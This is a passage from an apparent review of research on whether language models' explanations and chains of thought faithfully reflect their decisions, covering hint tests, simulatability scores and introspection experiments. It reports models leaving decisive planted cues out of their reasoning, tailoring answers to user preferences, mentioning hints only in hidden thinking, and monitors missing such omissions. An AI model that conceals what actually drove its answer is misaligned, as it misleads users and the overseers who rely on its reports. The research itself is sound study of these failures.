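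The hints METR copied from Anthropic's earlier evaluation were much easier. All the models could use them without writing anything, so there was no strong reason to expect the text to mention them. The omission could still be harmful, but it is a poor guide to what happens when a model needs written reasoning. METR also used a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues reliably, which may have made them mention the clues more often than usual.

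### The case for calling it incompleteness

Zaman and Srivastava published their objection to the test in December 2025 and revised it in 2026. They see narratives as compressed accounts, so they argue that a narrative that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful.

They first reproduced the usual result with the three small models, question sets and hints from their mediation analysis. The test labelled about 80% or more of switched cases unfaithful for every model, question set and hint, and nearly all of them when the hint was a metadata tag or black squares. The rates were somewhat lower for two larger models, the lowest being about 65%.

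They then put the flagged narratives through the filler test, which replaces the reasoning with "...", and the unlearning test. The table shows how many flagged narratives passed on easy school science questions with the professor's hint.

| Model | Flagged narratives | Passed the filler test | Passed the unlearning test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,181 | 531 of 1,181 (45%) | 239 of 711 (34%) |
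| Llama 3.2 3B | 158 | 61 of 158 (39%) | 54 of 83 (65%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 318 | 44 of 78 (56%) | 25 of 28 (89%) |

Many narratives that the hint test flags as unfaithful therefore pass a test of something else, and in some models more than half of those tested do. But the 89% for Llama 3 8B comes from only 28 of its 318 flagged narratives, largely because many of the others were empty or contained no real text. The results also depend on the questions. None of Gemma's 83 flagged narratives passed either test on a set of yes-or-no questions with the same hint.

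If replacing the reasoning with "..." changes the answer, the hint was not enough by itself and the text mattered. Passing the unlearning test is weaker evidence that the hint affected the answer through the written steps, because that test covers only cases where the model could follow the hint without those steps.

Next, Zaman and Srivastava checked whether models would mention the hint if they had more attempts. They drew 128 samples for each question and kept the *n* samples that switched to the hinted answer. If *c* of these mention the hint, the probability that at least one of *k* randomly chosen samples does so is

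faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples from *n*.

With the professor's hint, this probability came close to 0.9 for Gemma at *k* = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. With tags and black squares, extra samples hardly helped the small models. The larger Qwen3-32B improved with all three hints, though less with tags and squares.

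Zaman and Srivastava take the rise for the professor's hint as a sign of incompleteness. They argue that if models were faithful only at random, the curves for different hints would have similar shapes, perhaps with different starting points. This argument seems weak because different starting points alone can produce very different curves. On the school science questions, Gemma's single answers mentioned the professor in 17% of switched cases and the tag in 0.4%. If each sample were an independent draw at these rates, the probability of at least one mention in 16 would be

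- professor: 1 − 0.83¹⁶ = 95%
- tag: 1 − 0.996¹⁶ = 6%.

The model probably mentions the hint more often on some questions than on others, so the real curves may not match these numbers. But the same explanation could account for a steep curve or a flat one, and neither shows why the model left out the hint in a particular sample.

The judge is another source of uncertainty. Zaman and Srivastava labelled 100 cases by hand and found that the judge had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. This works out to 16 mentions in the hand labels and 14 in the judge's, with only five in common. The judge's overall rate was about right, but its labels for individual narratives were unreliable. Zaman and Srivastava also repeated the filler and unlearning tests on narratives that contained no words from the hint, and the results changed little.

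The paper's best evidence is its mediation analysis, which found that unmentioned hints often affected the answer partly through the written reasoning. The reasoning sometimes made the other options less likely, as well as making the hinted one more likely. In one example, the question was what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a hint, the model wrote that the path must be complete, and answered "closed". When a tag pointed to "open", it wrote that the path must be unobstructed and therefore open. The model never mentioned the tag, but its reasoning contains a bad argument that may have helped it reach the hinted answer.

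They also used the logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate activations into words. In narratives that never mentioned the professor, it found words from the hint in the activations near "answer", "however" and the step numbers. Like a probe, this shows that the information was present at those points but not that the network used it there.

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that an unmentioned hint doesn't by itself prove that the reasoning is unfaithful, though they do not claim that all written reasoning is faithful. Their evidence supports this conclusion, but it is less clear that the reasoning is faithful in most of the cases where the hint is left out.

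### Why the omission still matters

Someone who reads the explanation about the electrical path will probably conclude that the model misunderstands circuits. She might then give it better information about electricity, when she should remove the answer tags from the prompt. The explanation misleads her about the cause of the mistake even if every written step affected the answer.

Keeping the reasoning short is a good reason to leave out minor influences, but the test includes only cases where the hint seems to have changed the answer, and mentioning the hint would take about ten words. Zaman and Srivastava attribute much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight token limits, yet their experiment gave models more attempts rather than more tokens per attempt. Young reports that Chen, Benton and colleagues found that reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned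 it, which a shortage of space doesn't explain very well.

A user also normally sees only one explanation. If each sample had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of sixteen samples mentioned it would be about 90%, but 87% of users would still get an explanation that left it out. Repeated sampling is more useful to an auditor, who can compare many explanations of the same answer and investigate a factor that appears in only a few.

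Which text the user sees also matters, because many reasoning models write a long passage of thinking and then a shorter answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched both parts for words related to the hint in 10,506 switched cases. Such words appeared only in the thinking in 55.4% of cases, in both parts in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. A model can therefore score well when its thinking is checked, while a user who reads only the answer learns nothing about the hint.

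An incomplete narrative can still help detect that something is wrong. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the question and the model's reasoning, but not the clue, and asked it whether the model had used one. o3 detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. But METR had told o3 to look for exactly this behaviour. Gema and colleagues had two other models look for answers tailored to a user's preference. These monitors tended to do worse in conditions where more of the tailoring went unreported.

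As with the postcode in the loan example, whether to call the omission "incomplete" or "unfaithful" depends partly on the claims in the narrative and how readers will interpret them. Either way, leaving out a decisive hint is a failure for anyone who relies on the explanation to learn why the model chose an answer. But the omission is very little evidence about whether the written steps affected the answer.

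### The opposite mistake with 36 + 59

The 36 + 59 experiment is evidence that an algorithm description was wrong, but it doesn't prove that models' written reasoning is unfaithful, because it didn't test a reasoning narrative. Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1, although its attribution graph contained no identified carry. The model gave this explanation after it had already answered in one word, so there were no written steps that could have led to 95.

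Suppose the model had instead written this before answering: "6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1. Then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so the answer is 95." We could test these steps by changing "carry 1" to "carry 0" and letting the model continue. If it then answered 85, the answer would depend on the written carry. This could be true even if the network never carries when it adds without writing out steps, because later forward passes can read the 1 from the text.

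If the model still answered 95, the result would be ambiguous, as with any inserted error. We can't use the graph for the one-word answer to predict the result, because it describes how the network adds when it has no written carry to read.

The claim about decision factors is also separate. Experimenters could add a cue to the addition problem, such as "my teacher says it's 85". If the model switched to 85 without mentioning the teacher, its explanation would leave out a decisive factor, but that omission would not show whether the model carries digits when it adds.

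### Scoring the loan explanation claim by claim

In the loan example, the model declines the applicant because her ratio of 0.5 is above its limit of 0.4. Now suppose someone adds a note to the file saying, "The branch manager thinks this application should be approved." The model writes: "Debts of 1,500 divided by income of 3,000 is 0.5. The limit for this kind of loan is 0.6, so the application passes." It answers "Approved" and doesn't mention the note.

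Suppose researchers then run four checks, with these results.

| Claim | Check | Result | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution: the debts affected the approval | Raise the debts to 2,400 and keep the note | "Declined" | True |
| Attribution: no other decisive factor, as most readers would assume | Remove the note | "Declined" | False, because the note was decisive |
| Narrative: the written limit led to the approval | Change the written 0.6 to 0.4 and keep the note | "Declined" | True |
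| Algorithm description: the model applies a limit of 0.6 to this kind of loan | Submit similar applications without the note | The model declines everyone above 0.4 | False |

The planted-cue test would label the whole explanation unfaithful because of the missing note, the problem in the second row. It would not detect that the written limit affected the answer or that the model doesn't normally use that limit.

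If the model had added "the branch manager's recommendation also persuaded me", the test would label the explanation faithful, but the rule about the 0.6 limit would still be false. Another applicant with a ratio of 0.5 might read the explanation, apply for the same kind of loan without a note from the manager, and be declined.

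## Judging explanations by whether they help predict the model

Simulatability is how much an explanation improves an observer's predictions of the model's behaviour on other inputs. For example, a loan applicant might read the reasons for another applicant's decision to predict how the model would treat her own application. The explanation could help her whether it describes a procedure, lists factors or sets out steps. Because simulatability depends only on the observer's predictions, researchers can use it to compare explanations of different kinds.

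### How to score an explanation

The observer is usually another language model, called the predictor. It sees a question, the model's answer and a related question, and predicts how the model will answer the related question. It then makes the prediction again with the model's explanation of its first answer. The researchers put the related question to the model and count how often each prediction was right:

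gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

If the predictor is right about 70 of 100 related questions without explanations and 80 with them, the gain is 10 percentage points. A predictor that starts at 95% could never gain 10 points, so Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

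In the example this is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%, which is the net share of wrong predictions that the explanations corrected. They might have corrected 14 of the 30 wrong predictions and made four correct ones wrong. A negative score means the predictor did better without the explanations.

The comparison with a baseline comes from Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. Without it, an explanation would get credit for answers that the observer could have guessed from the question. In their test, the observer predicted the same answer that the explanation was about, so an explanation could score well just by restating the answer. They therefore separated explanations that gave the answer away from those that didn't, calculated the gain in each group and averaged the two:

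adjusted score = ½ × (gain among revealing explanations + gain among the others).

Weighting the groups equally stops the larger one from dominating. The researchers estimate that people's own explanations gave the answer away about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on another.

Predicting the model's answer to a different question mostly avoids this problem. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give the example of a model's explanation that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect the model to answer that penguins can fly too. The researchers measured precision, the share of related questions on which the model's answer matched what people inferred from the explanation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored about 80% on questions with two possible answers, where guessing would score about 50%.

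An explanation can be factually correct and still mislead people about how the model will answer related questions. GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork, but it also said pork belly was not hard to find there. Precision did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations, so Chen and colleagues doubt that training models on human approval would be enough to fix the problem.

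### Eighteen models and seven datasets

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models made yes-or-no judgements about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, income, bank marketing and whether an employee would leave, and also chose between two actions in moral dilemmas. The researchers used 1,000 pairs of questions from each of the seven datasets.

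For the six datasets of records, the related question was another real record that differed from the original in at most two features. Artificially editing a record can produce a patient who makes no medical sense. The researchers used five models as predictors, four of which were also among the 18, and averaged their accuracy.

Explanations from every model improved prediction accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalised gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best explanations corrected about a third of wrong predictions on balance. The table gives the results for 12 of the models, in percent.

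| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8 | 70.1 | 17.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4 | 81.2 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5 | 79.5 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0 | 79.5 | 26.8 |
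| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5 | 81.8 | 33.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 30.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 |

Larger models did not always score higher. Each larger Qwen model scored higher than the one before. Gemma's score doubled between 1 billion and 4 billion parameters and then levelled off. The proprietary models showed no clear trend, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower than the smaller Sonnet. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size helps only up to a modest level of capability. More reasoning improved Claude Sonnet 4.5's score slightly but did not improve GPT-5.2's.

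The normalised gain varied widely between tasks. Across all models, it was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B on the dilemmas it was −30.4%, meaning that predictors did much worse with its explanations than without them.

In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, although someone relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight again.

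Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This was true of about 15% of explanations from the smallest Qwen model and 6% to 9% of those from the proprietary models they list. But this count doesn't depend on what the predictors would have said without the explanation, so some of these explanations may only have failed to correct a mistake the predictors would have made anyway.

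Inconsistency also limits the score, because nobody can perfectly predict a model that sometimes answers the same question differently. Even a predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most common answer to every question would reach a normalised gain of only 77.8%. That is more than twice the 35.6% achieved using its explanations, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

### Comparing chains of thought with other explanations

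Hong and Roth used the gain to compare explanations in different formats. They took 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about the same passage, from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. The models were Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the predictor was GPT-5-mini.

The models wrote the chains of thought and the post-hoc explanations. The attributions read like self-reports but came from an external method, MExGen. The researchers put its top-ranked sentence or word into a template such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table gives the gain in percentage points, counting a prediction as right only if it exactly matched the model's answer.

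| Model | Chain of thought | Post-hoc explanation | Attributed sentence | Attributed word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.0 | 3.2 | 16.9 | −0.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.4 | 2.8 | 9.9 | −1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22.3 | 4.5 | 14.7 | 0.6 |

Chains of thought helped most for all three models, followed by attributed sentences. Single words were nearly useless. In one example the word was "Arthur", from a question about who patented an engine, and the predictor could learn almost nothing from it about the next question. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote the attributions as fluent prose, the gain was only about 2 points, so fluency did not make them more useful.

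It is unclear how much of this gain comes from learning about the model. Hong and Roth describe the predictor as seeing the original input, but the prompts in their appendix contain the two questions and the first answer without the passage. If the predictor didn't see the passage, a chain of thought or a quoted sentence would give it some of the text it needed. In one case, the predictor guessed 1890 when asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The chain of thought included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of *Western* Medicine, which anyone who had read the passage could have noticed, and the predictor correctly switched to "no answer".

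A check with randomly chosen sentences supports this concern but suggests it doesn't fully explain the results. For Llama, a random sentence produced a gain of about 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the sentence MExGen ranked highest. Length doesn't explain the results, since Llama's chains of thought averaged 31 words and its post-hoc explanations 26.

The ranking of formats may not hold elsewhere. Mayne and colleagues found that for Qwen 3 models, the explanation shown to the user gave a higher gain than the raw chain of thought. The chains averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the useful parts of the chains may have been harder to find. The predictors in that study also saw the complete records, so an explanation could not help by supplying missing text.

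The gains also depend on which model makes the predictions. When Hong and Roth replaced GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor, the gain from Llama's chains of thought fell from 24.0 to 17.9 points, and the gain from attributed sentences fell from 16.9 to 3.9.

### Where the gain comes from

Researchers can test whether an explanation contains information about a particular model by using it to predict a different model. Llama's chains of thought raised accuracy by 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini predicted Llama, and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models. About three-quarters of the gain carried over, and Hong and Roth conclude that most of the gain comes from information about the task rather than about Llama.

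Mayne and colleagues found something similar when they replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gain in percent for the top three models in each family.

| Family explained | Its own explanations | Explanations from other families |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
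| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

Explanations from other models gave 88% to 95% of the gain. The headline figure of about a third is therefore a poor measure of a model's self-knowledge. Another model can often identify which features usually matter for heart disease, and this helps predict any model that has learned the same thing.

The remaining advantage is small but appears in every family. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised how briefly she had worked there, while Claude cited her low salary, junior position, age and education. The related record showed a longer time at the company and more education, and the two models answered it differently. All five predictors were right with the explanation from the model they were predicting and wrong with the other model's. Mayne and colleagues attribute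 the advantage to privileged self-knowledge.

Explanations may also help by correcting predictors' tendency to expect the model's answer to change. When the answer stayed the same, the predictor Qwen3-32B wrongly expected a change 39% of the time without an explanation and 20% of the time with one. Mayne and colleagues count this as a benefit of explanations. But an explanation could make an answer seem stable by giving several reasons for it, even if they weren't the real ones. GPT-5 mini expected a change less often to begin with, and explanations raised its accuracy by only about 5 points, compared with 12 for Qwen3-32B. Gains measured with different predictors are therefore hard to compare.

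The score also depends on which related questions are chosen. Suppose the loan model declines anyone whose debts exceed 1,200 a month, but its stated rule is to decline anyone whose debts exceed 40% of monthly income. For an applicant who earns 3,000 a month, the two rules are identical, because 40% of 3,000 is 1,200. If the related applications change only her debts, the false explanation will predict every decision correctly. It will fail only if they change her income enough that the two rules give different decisions.

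When the model adds correctly, no choice of related questions can show whether it carries, because carrying gives the same answers as any other correct procedure. Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of itself as using the column method is probably false, but a predictor that can't add would get every sum right by following it, so the description would have a normalised gain of 100%. A predictor that can already add would gain nothing from this description or from a true one. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which requires the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation's steps to match the model's internal mechanisms. Simulatability is at best evidence of behavioural faithfulness.

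A true explanation can also fail the test because the observer can't use it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model's weights, which determine its behaviour exactly but give a human reader almost no information.

A good score also doesn't show that an explanation is complete. Zaman and Srivastava point out that a chain of thought that omits a hint in the prompt can still let an observer reproduce the model's prediction. If every related application includes the branch manager's note, an observer may predict all the model's decisions from an explanation that leaves out the note. Researchers can expose the omission by asking the observer to predict the decision on the same application without the note.

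Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use this idea to train models. They add a hint to a question and reward reasoning that lets a predictor work out what the model would answer without the hint. The reasoning therefore has to admit the hint's influence when it changed the answer and not claim any when it didn't. They score the predictor with

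√(share of influenced answers it detects × share of uninfluenced answers it clears).

Training raised this score by about 35 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With varied related questions instead of hints, accuracy rose by only about 2 points. The method therefore seems much better at getting a model to report a known type of influence than at making its reasoning more informative in general. The improvement with hints also did not extend to hints that argued *against* an option. Before training, larger models were no more faithful than smaller ones, which fits the mixed trend among the 18 models.

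### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that current faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations. Many of these tests alter the input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. They rely on assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in 2020, and Herrewijnen and colleagues think none of these assumptions holds for language models.

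| Assumption | Objection |
| --- | --- |
| Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way | Even one model can give different answers and explanations when it runs the same prompt twice |
| A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar | Removing a comma can change the answer |
| Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently | The model may ignore the input and answer from its own knowledge |

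They also warn that altered text can be unnatural enough to make a model refuse, or can contain patterns that help the model pass the test.

These concerns justify caution, but researchers can address several of them without abandoning the tests. They can run each prompt many times and measure how much harmless changes in wording affect the answer. They can also avoid unnatural edits by using real records, as Mayne and colleagues did. If a model claims to have relied on certain words but gives the same answer without them, that may be a failure the test should find. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that such a result can be evidence of unfaithfulness, though the words could also be redundant. They don't discuss simulatability separately because they consider it rooted in faithfulness and plausibility.

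The paper argues that researchers should also evaluate actionability, meaning whether an explanation helps people make better-informed decisions and act on them. A model could translate the output of a technical explanation method into plain language, give a doctor the evidence for and against several diagnoses, or present different sides of a question to a group. Researchers could test whether such explanations help by comparing people's accuracy, confidence and speed with and without them. The paper is an opinion piece and reports no such experiment.

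Actionability can't replace faithfulness, and Herrewijnen and colleagues don't claim that it can. They say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their alternative still needs some way to check faithfulness, which is the problem they started with. Better decisions would not provide that check, because the users of Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined system also make better decisions, even though its highlights are random.

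Whether an explanation helps predict the model matters more for some decisions than others. A doctor can check an argument for a diagnosis against the patient's records, and a good argument is useful even if the model reached its answer some other way. A declined applicant who plans to apply again needs to know which changes would affect the model's decision. If the explanation cites her debts but the model decided by postcode, she could spend a year paying them off and be declined again.

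## Whether an explanation draws on the computation it describes

A true explanation of a model's loan decision can help the applicant even if the model based it on how lenders usually decide rather than on its own computation. But explanations produced this way tend to be wrong when the model decides in an unusual way, which is when people most need an explanation.

### Accuracy and access

An explanation is accurate if its claims are true. A model has access if the state that produced its answer also causally affects its explanation. Researchers can test for this by changing that state, keeping the words of the conversation the same, and checking whether the explanation changes.

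Suppose the loan model declines anyone with debts above 1,200 and gives an applicant the explanation that her debts were too high. If it would have given this explanation whatever had happened inside the network, the explanation is accurate, but the model produced it without access to its own computation. Much of the predictive gain that Mayne and colleagues measured could come from explanations like this, since explanations from other models improved predictions nearly as much.

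Now suppose that the postcode set the limit. Information about the postcode inside the network might lead the model's explanation to emphasize the debts more strongly without mentioning the postcode. The model would have access to the real cause, but its explanation would still mislead the applicant.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) shows that a model's explanation can draw on its internal activations and still be wrong. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 what came to mind when it read a sentence about a crooked painting, and inserted the word "bread" as its reply. When they asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually apologised and called it an accident. They then added a representation of "bread" to the activations from before the reply, without changing the text. The model now accepted the word as intentional, and said it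 had been thinking of a short story in which "bread" came after a line about a crooked painting.

The model's claim about its intention therefore depended on its earlier activations, but the short story was a false decision-factor attribution. This dependence may also be unreliable, since in a related test Opus 4.1 detected a concept planted in its activations only about 20% of the time, even with the best set-up.

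### A model compared with an outside explainer

If a model has access to its own workings, it should be able to explain itself better than another model can. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tests this by fine-tuning "explainer" models to answer questions about a target model, using correct answers found by experimenting on the target. Some explainers start as copies of the target and others as different models.

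There are three tasks:

- **Describing internal features.** The explainer receives a direction in the target's activations, as a vector in the place where a word would normally go, and says which inputs activate it. For a direction that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer would be "city names".
- **Predicting the effect of swapped activations.** The explainer predicts whether activation patching, such as the swap between Paris and Rome, changes the target's answer, and to what.
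- **Predicting the effect of a removed input.** The target answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint. The explainer predicts what it would answer without the hint.

For the first task, the table gives the similarity to a reference description on a scale from 0 to 100. For the other two, it gives the percentage of predictions that were entirely right. The other model was Qwen3-8B when the target was Llama 3.1 8B, and Llama 3.1 8B when the target was Qwen3-8B.

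| Task | Target | Trained copy of the target | Other model, trained | Target without this training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal features | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Swapped activations | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Swapped activations | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 | 41.7 | 3.2 |
| Removed hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
| Removed hint | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8 | 56.7 | 8.1 |

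Training made the largest difference. Without it, Qwen3-8B predicted in only 8.6% of test cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the answer changed in about two-thirds of them. The copy also scored higher than the other model in every row, and it needed less data to learn to describe features. With 0.8% of the training features, the Llama copy reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached 24% to 66%.

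The researchers attribute the copy's advantage to privileged access to its own internals. Their results suggest that the advantage depends more on how similar the two models are than on whether they are the same model. Llama 3 8B, an earlier relative of Llama 3.1 8B, described the newer model's features as well as that model's own copy did, with a score of 77.0. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9. Its activations have a different format, so it needed a learned translation of each vector. When the researchers first trained that translation to match the two models' activations, the 70B model's score rose to 74.1.

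The swapping task provides even less evidence that the explainer reads the target's state. The researchers also trained explainers without showing them the activation to be inserted, which lowered the copy's score from 64.0 to 59.9 for Qwen and from 48.6 to 45.2 for Llama. Each copy still did better without the activation than the other model did with it. One likely reason is that a copy tends to give the same answer as the target to the same text, which helps it predict when the swap will change nothing.

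A copy could similarly predict the effect of removing a hint by working out how it would answer the question without it. It has no earlier decision to consult, because its prompt contains only the question, the hint and a request to say how the answer would change. The result shows that training can make a model much better at predicting its own behaviour, but a model can make these predictions without access to the state that produced a particular answer.

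Training changes the explainer but not the target model. All the explainers are therefore scored against the same correct answers, but even the copy of the target is describing the model as it was before training. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense. The scores don't show how well the trained copy would describe itself as it is now.

The hint task concerns decision-factor attributions, and the other two tasks concern parts of algorithm descriptions. Knowing that a feature responds to city names, or that a swap at one layer changes "France" to "Italy", does not amount to knowing the whole procedure. None of the tasks tests a reasoning narrative.

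The reference descriptions of features are also imperfect. The researchers examined 100 of the copy's descriptions that had received the lowest score. They attributed more than 40% of these low scores to poor reference descriptions and only about 27% to clear mistakes by the explainer.

A good description of when a feature is active may not explain what it does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this objection to a related method, in which one copy of a model turns an activation into English and another turns the English back into an activation. Training rewards both copies when the result matches the original, but Šekrst and Geld argue that a sentence can identify an activation while wrongly describing its role. In the addition example, "active for numbers near 60" could be a correct label for a feature without showing whether the network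 used that feature to estimate the sum.

### Looking for the cue inside the explanation

Eftekharizadeh asked whether the network uses a known cause of its answer when it later explains that answer. The cause was a planted cue, a sentence stating that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Across 2,116 questions, the cue increased how often the models chose that option by 68.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 63.8 for Llama 3.2 3B and 65.0 for Qwen3-8B.

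The models then had to complete "Why did you choose (B)? Because", with the hinted option in place of B. Explanations credited the cue in at most 1.8% of items for Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B, and in 6.4% for the fourth model, Qwen3-8B. Llama 3.2 1B was added later, and the cue had a weaker effect on it, of about 30 points.

The explanations nearly always left out a decisive factor, the cue. This is a failure of decision-factor attribution, but it doesn't show whether the models had access to the computation they were describing. The cue might have had no effect on the explanation, or it might have influenced the explanation without being mentioned.

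Eftekharizadeh therefore looked for three kinds of internal evidence that researchers often take as signs that a network uses a variable, and used a separate control for each.

| Evidence | Encouraging result | Control | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A few components carry most of the cue's effect on the explanation | The top components had 2.42 times the effect of random ones in one set of questions | Random components of the same kind from the same layers, checked on a separate set | 1.85 times, below the required 2 |
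| Activations copied from the answering run change the explanation | A shift of 0.194 | Activations from a run in which the cue named a different option | Almost the same shift, 0.189 |
| A direction in the activations reveals which option the cue named | It accounted for 94% to 97% of the relevant variation in new questions | A direction fitted to scrambled labels | No model in the main set of three passed |

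Activations copied from elsewhere can disturb a network whatever information they carry. Much of the shift here came from misaligned text, because the activations for the cue landed on other words. Eftekharizadeh fixed the alignment with a neutral sentence of the same length. The difference between the two cues was then −0.0017, with a 95% interval from −0.041 to 0.022. This result is compatible with a small effect specific to the cue, but doesn't establish one.

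### The direction fitted to scrambled labels

To find a direction for the cue, Eftekharizadeh modelled the network's state just before it answered as

state = effect of the question + effect of the option the cue names + noise.

If the same question appears once with a cue for B and once with a cue for D, subtracting one state from the other removes the effect of the question:

state with D − state with B = effect of D − effect of B + noise.

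Fitting this to many questions gives an estimated effect for each option, and therefore a direction from B to D that can be applied to new questions. Eftekharizadeh then either erased the part of the state that lay along this direction or replaced it with the value from the run with the other cue. The effect on the first word of the explanation was

Δ = shift in the word's probabilities from the edit / shift from really changing the cue.

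A value of 1 means that the edit had as much effect as changing the cue in the prompt. The largest effect, from erasing the direction in Llama 3.2 3B, was 0.0028, or 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue, and its 95% interval excluded zero. It was also clearly larger than the effect of a random direction drawn to match the general spread of the activations, a control that many researchers would have accepted as sufficient.

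For a stricter control, Eftekharizadeh randomly reassigned the option labels for each question used in the fitting, so that a change from B to D might count as a change from A to C, and then computed a new direction with the same procedure. If the original direction works because it represents which option the cue named, the direction computed from scrambled labels should have a much smaller effect.

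In Llama 3.2 3B, the scrambled edits reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. This exceeded the limit Eftekharizadeh had set in advance, which required a control's share to be below half even at the upper end of its 95% interval. The procedure could therefore account for an effect about 0.17% to 0.21% as large as that of a real cue change, leaving only about 0.07% to 0.11% that might be specific to the cue. The scrambled edits were about as large as the original ones, so a difference in size doesn't explain the result.

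This control may be a little too strict. The scrambled direction comes from the same activation differences as the original, which all came from changing the cue, so it could still carry some information about the cue despite its wrong labels. Scrambling also changes which pairs of options appear together, so Eftekharizadeh calls the comparison a stress test and doesn't claim it isolates the cue's identity.

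Both Qwen models failed. Neither edit had a detectable effect in Qwen3-1.7B. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the value along the direction had a statistically detectable effect, but it was only about 0.01% as large as the effect of actually changing the cue.

### One qualified pass

Eftekharizadeh tested Llama 3.2 1B after the other three models. It met the criterion when the edit replaced the value along the cue direction. The effect was 0.00047, or about 0.05% of the effect of a real cue change, and it exceeded both controls in all three repetitions with different random seeds. Erasing the direction had no detectable effect.

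Two other factors could explain this pass. First, the edits along the cue direction were roughly three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as those along the random one, and a larger edit may have a larger effect. Second, when the model has to explain why it chose B, changing the cue from B to D makes the expert not only name a different option but also disagree with the model's answer. The disagreement alone might change the explanation, regardless of which option the expert named.

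Eftekharizadeh reports the result as a pass, but concludes that the experiments don't settle whether access exists. A failed test shows only that access is "not established" for the route tested. The edits changed one direction at one position in the text, in a layer chosen because the cue was easiest to detect there. The network might use the cue across several positions, in a form that a single direction can't capture, or in a later layer.

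The cue also remained in the prompt, so the model could have written an accurate explanation by rereading the information about the expert, without using the state that produced the answer. The prompt always asked about the hinted option, even when the model had not followed the cue, so some explanations defended an answer the model would not have given.

### A shared source for choices and reports

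*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, October 2026) gives more positive evidence about decision-factor attributions. The paper distinguishes faithfulness, meaning that a report matches the model's behaviour, from grounding, meaning that the report arises from the process it describes. It uses "introspection" only for reports that have both.

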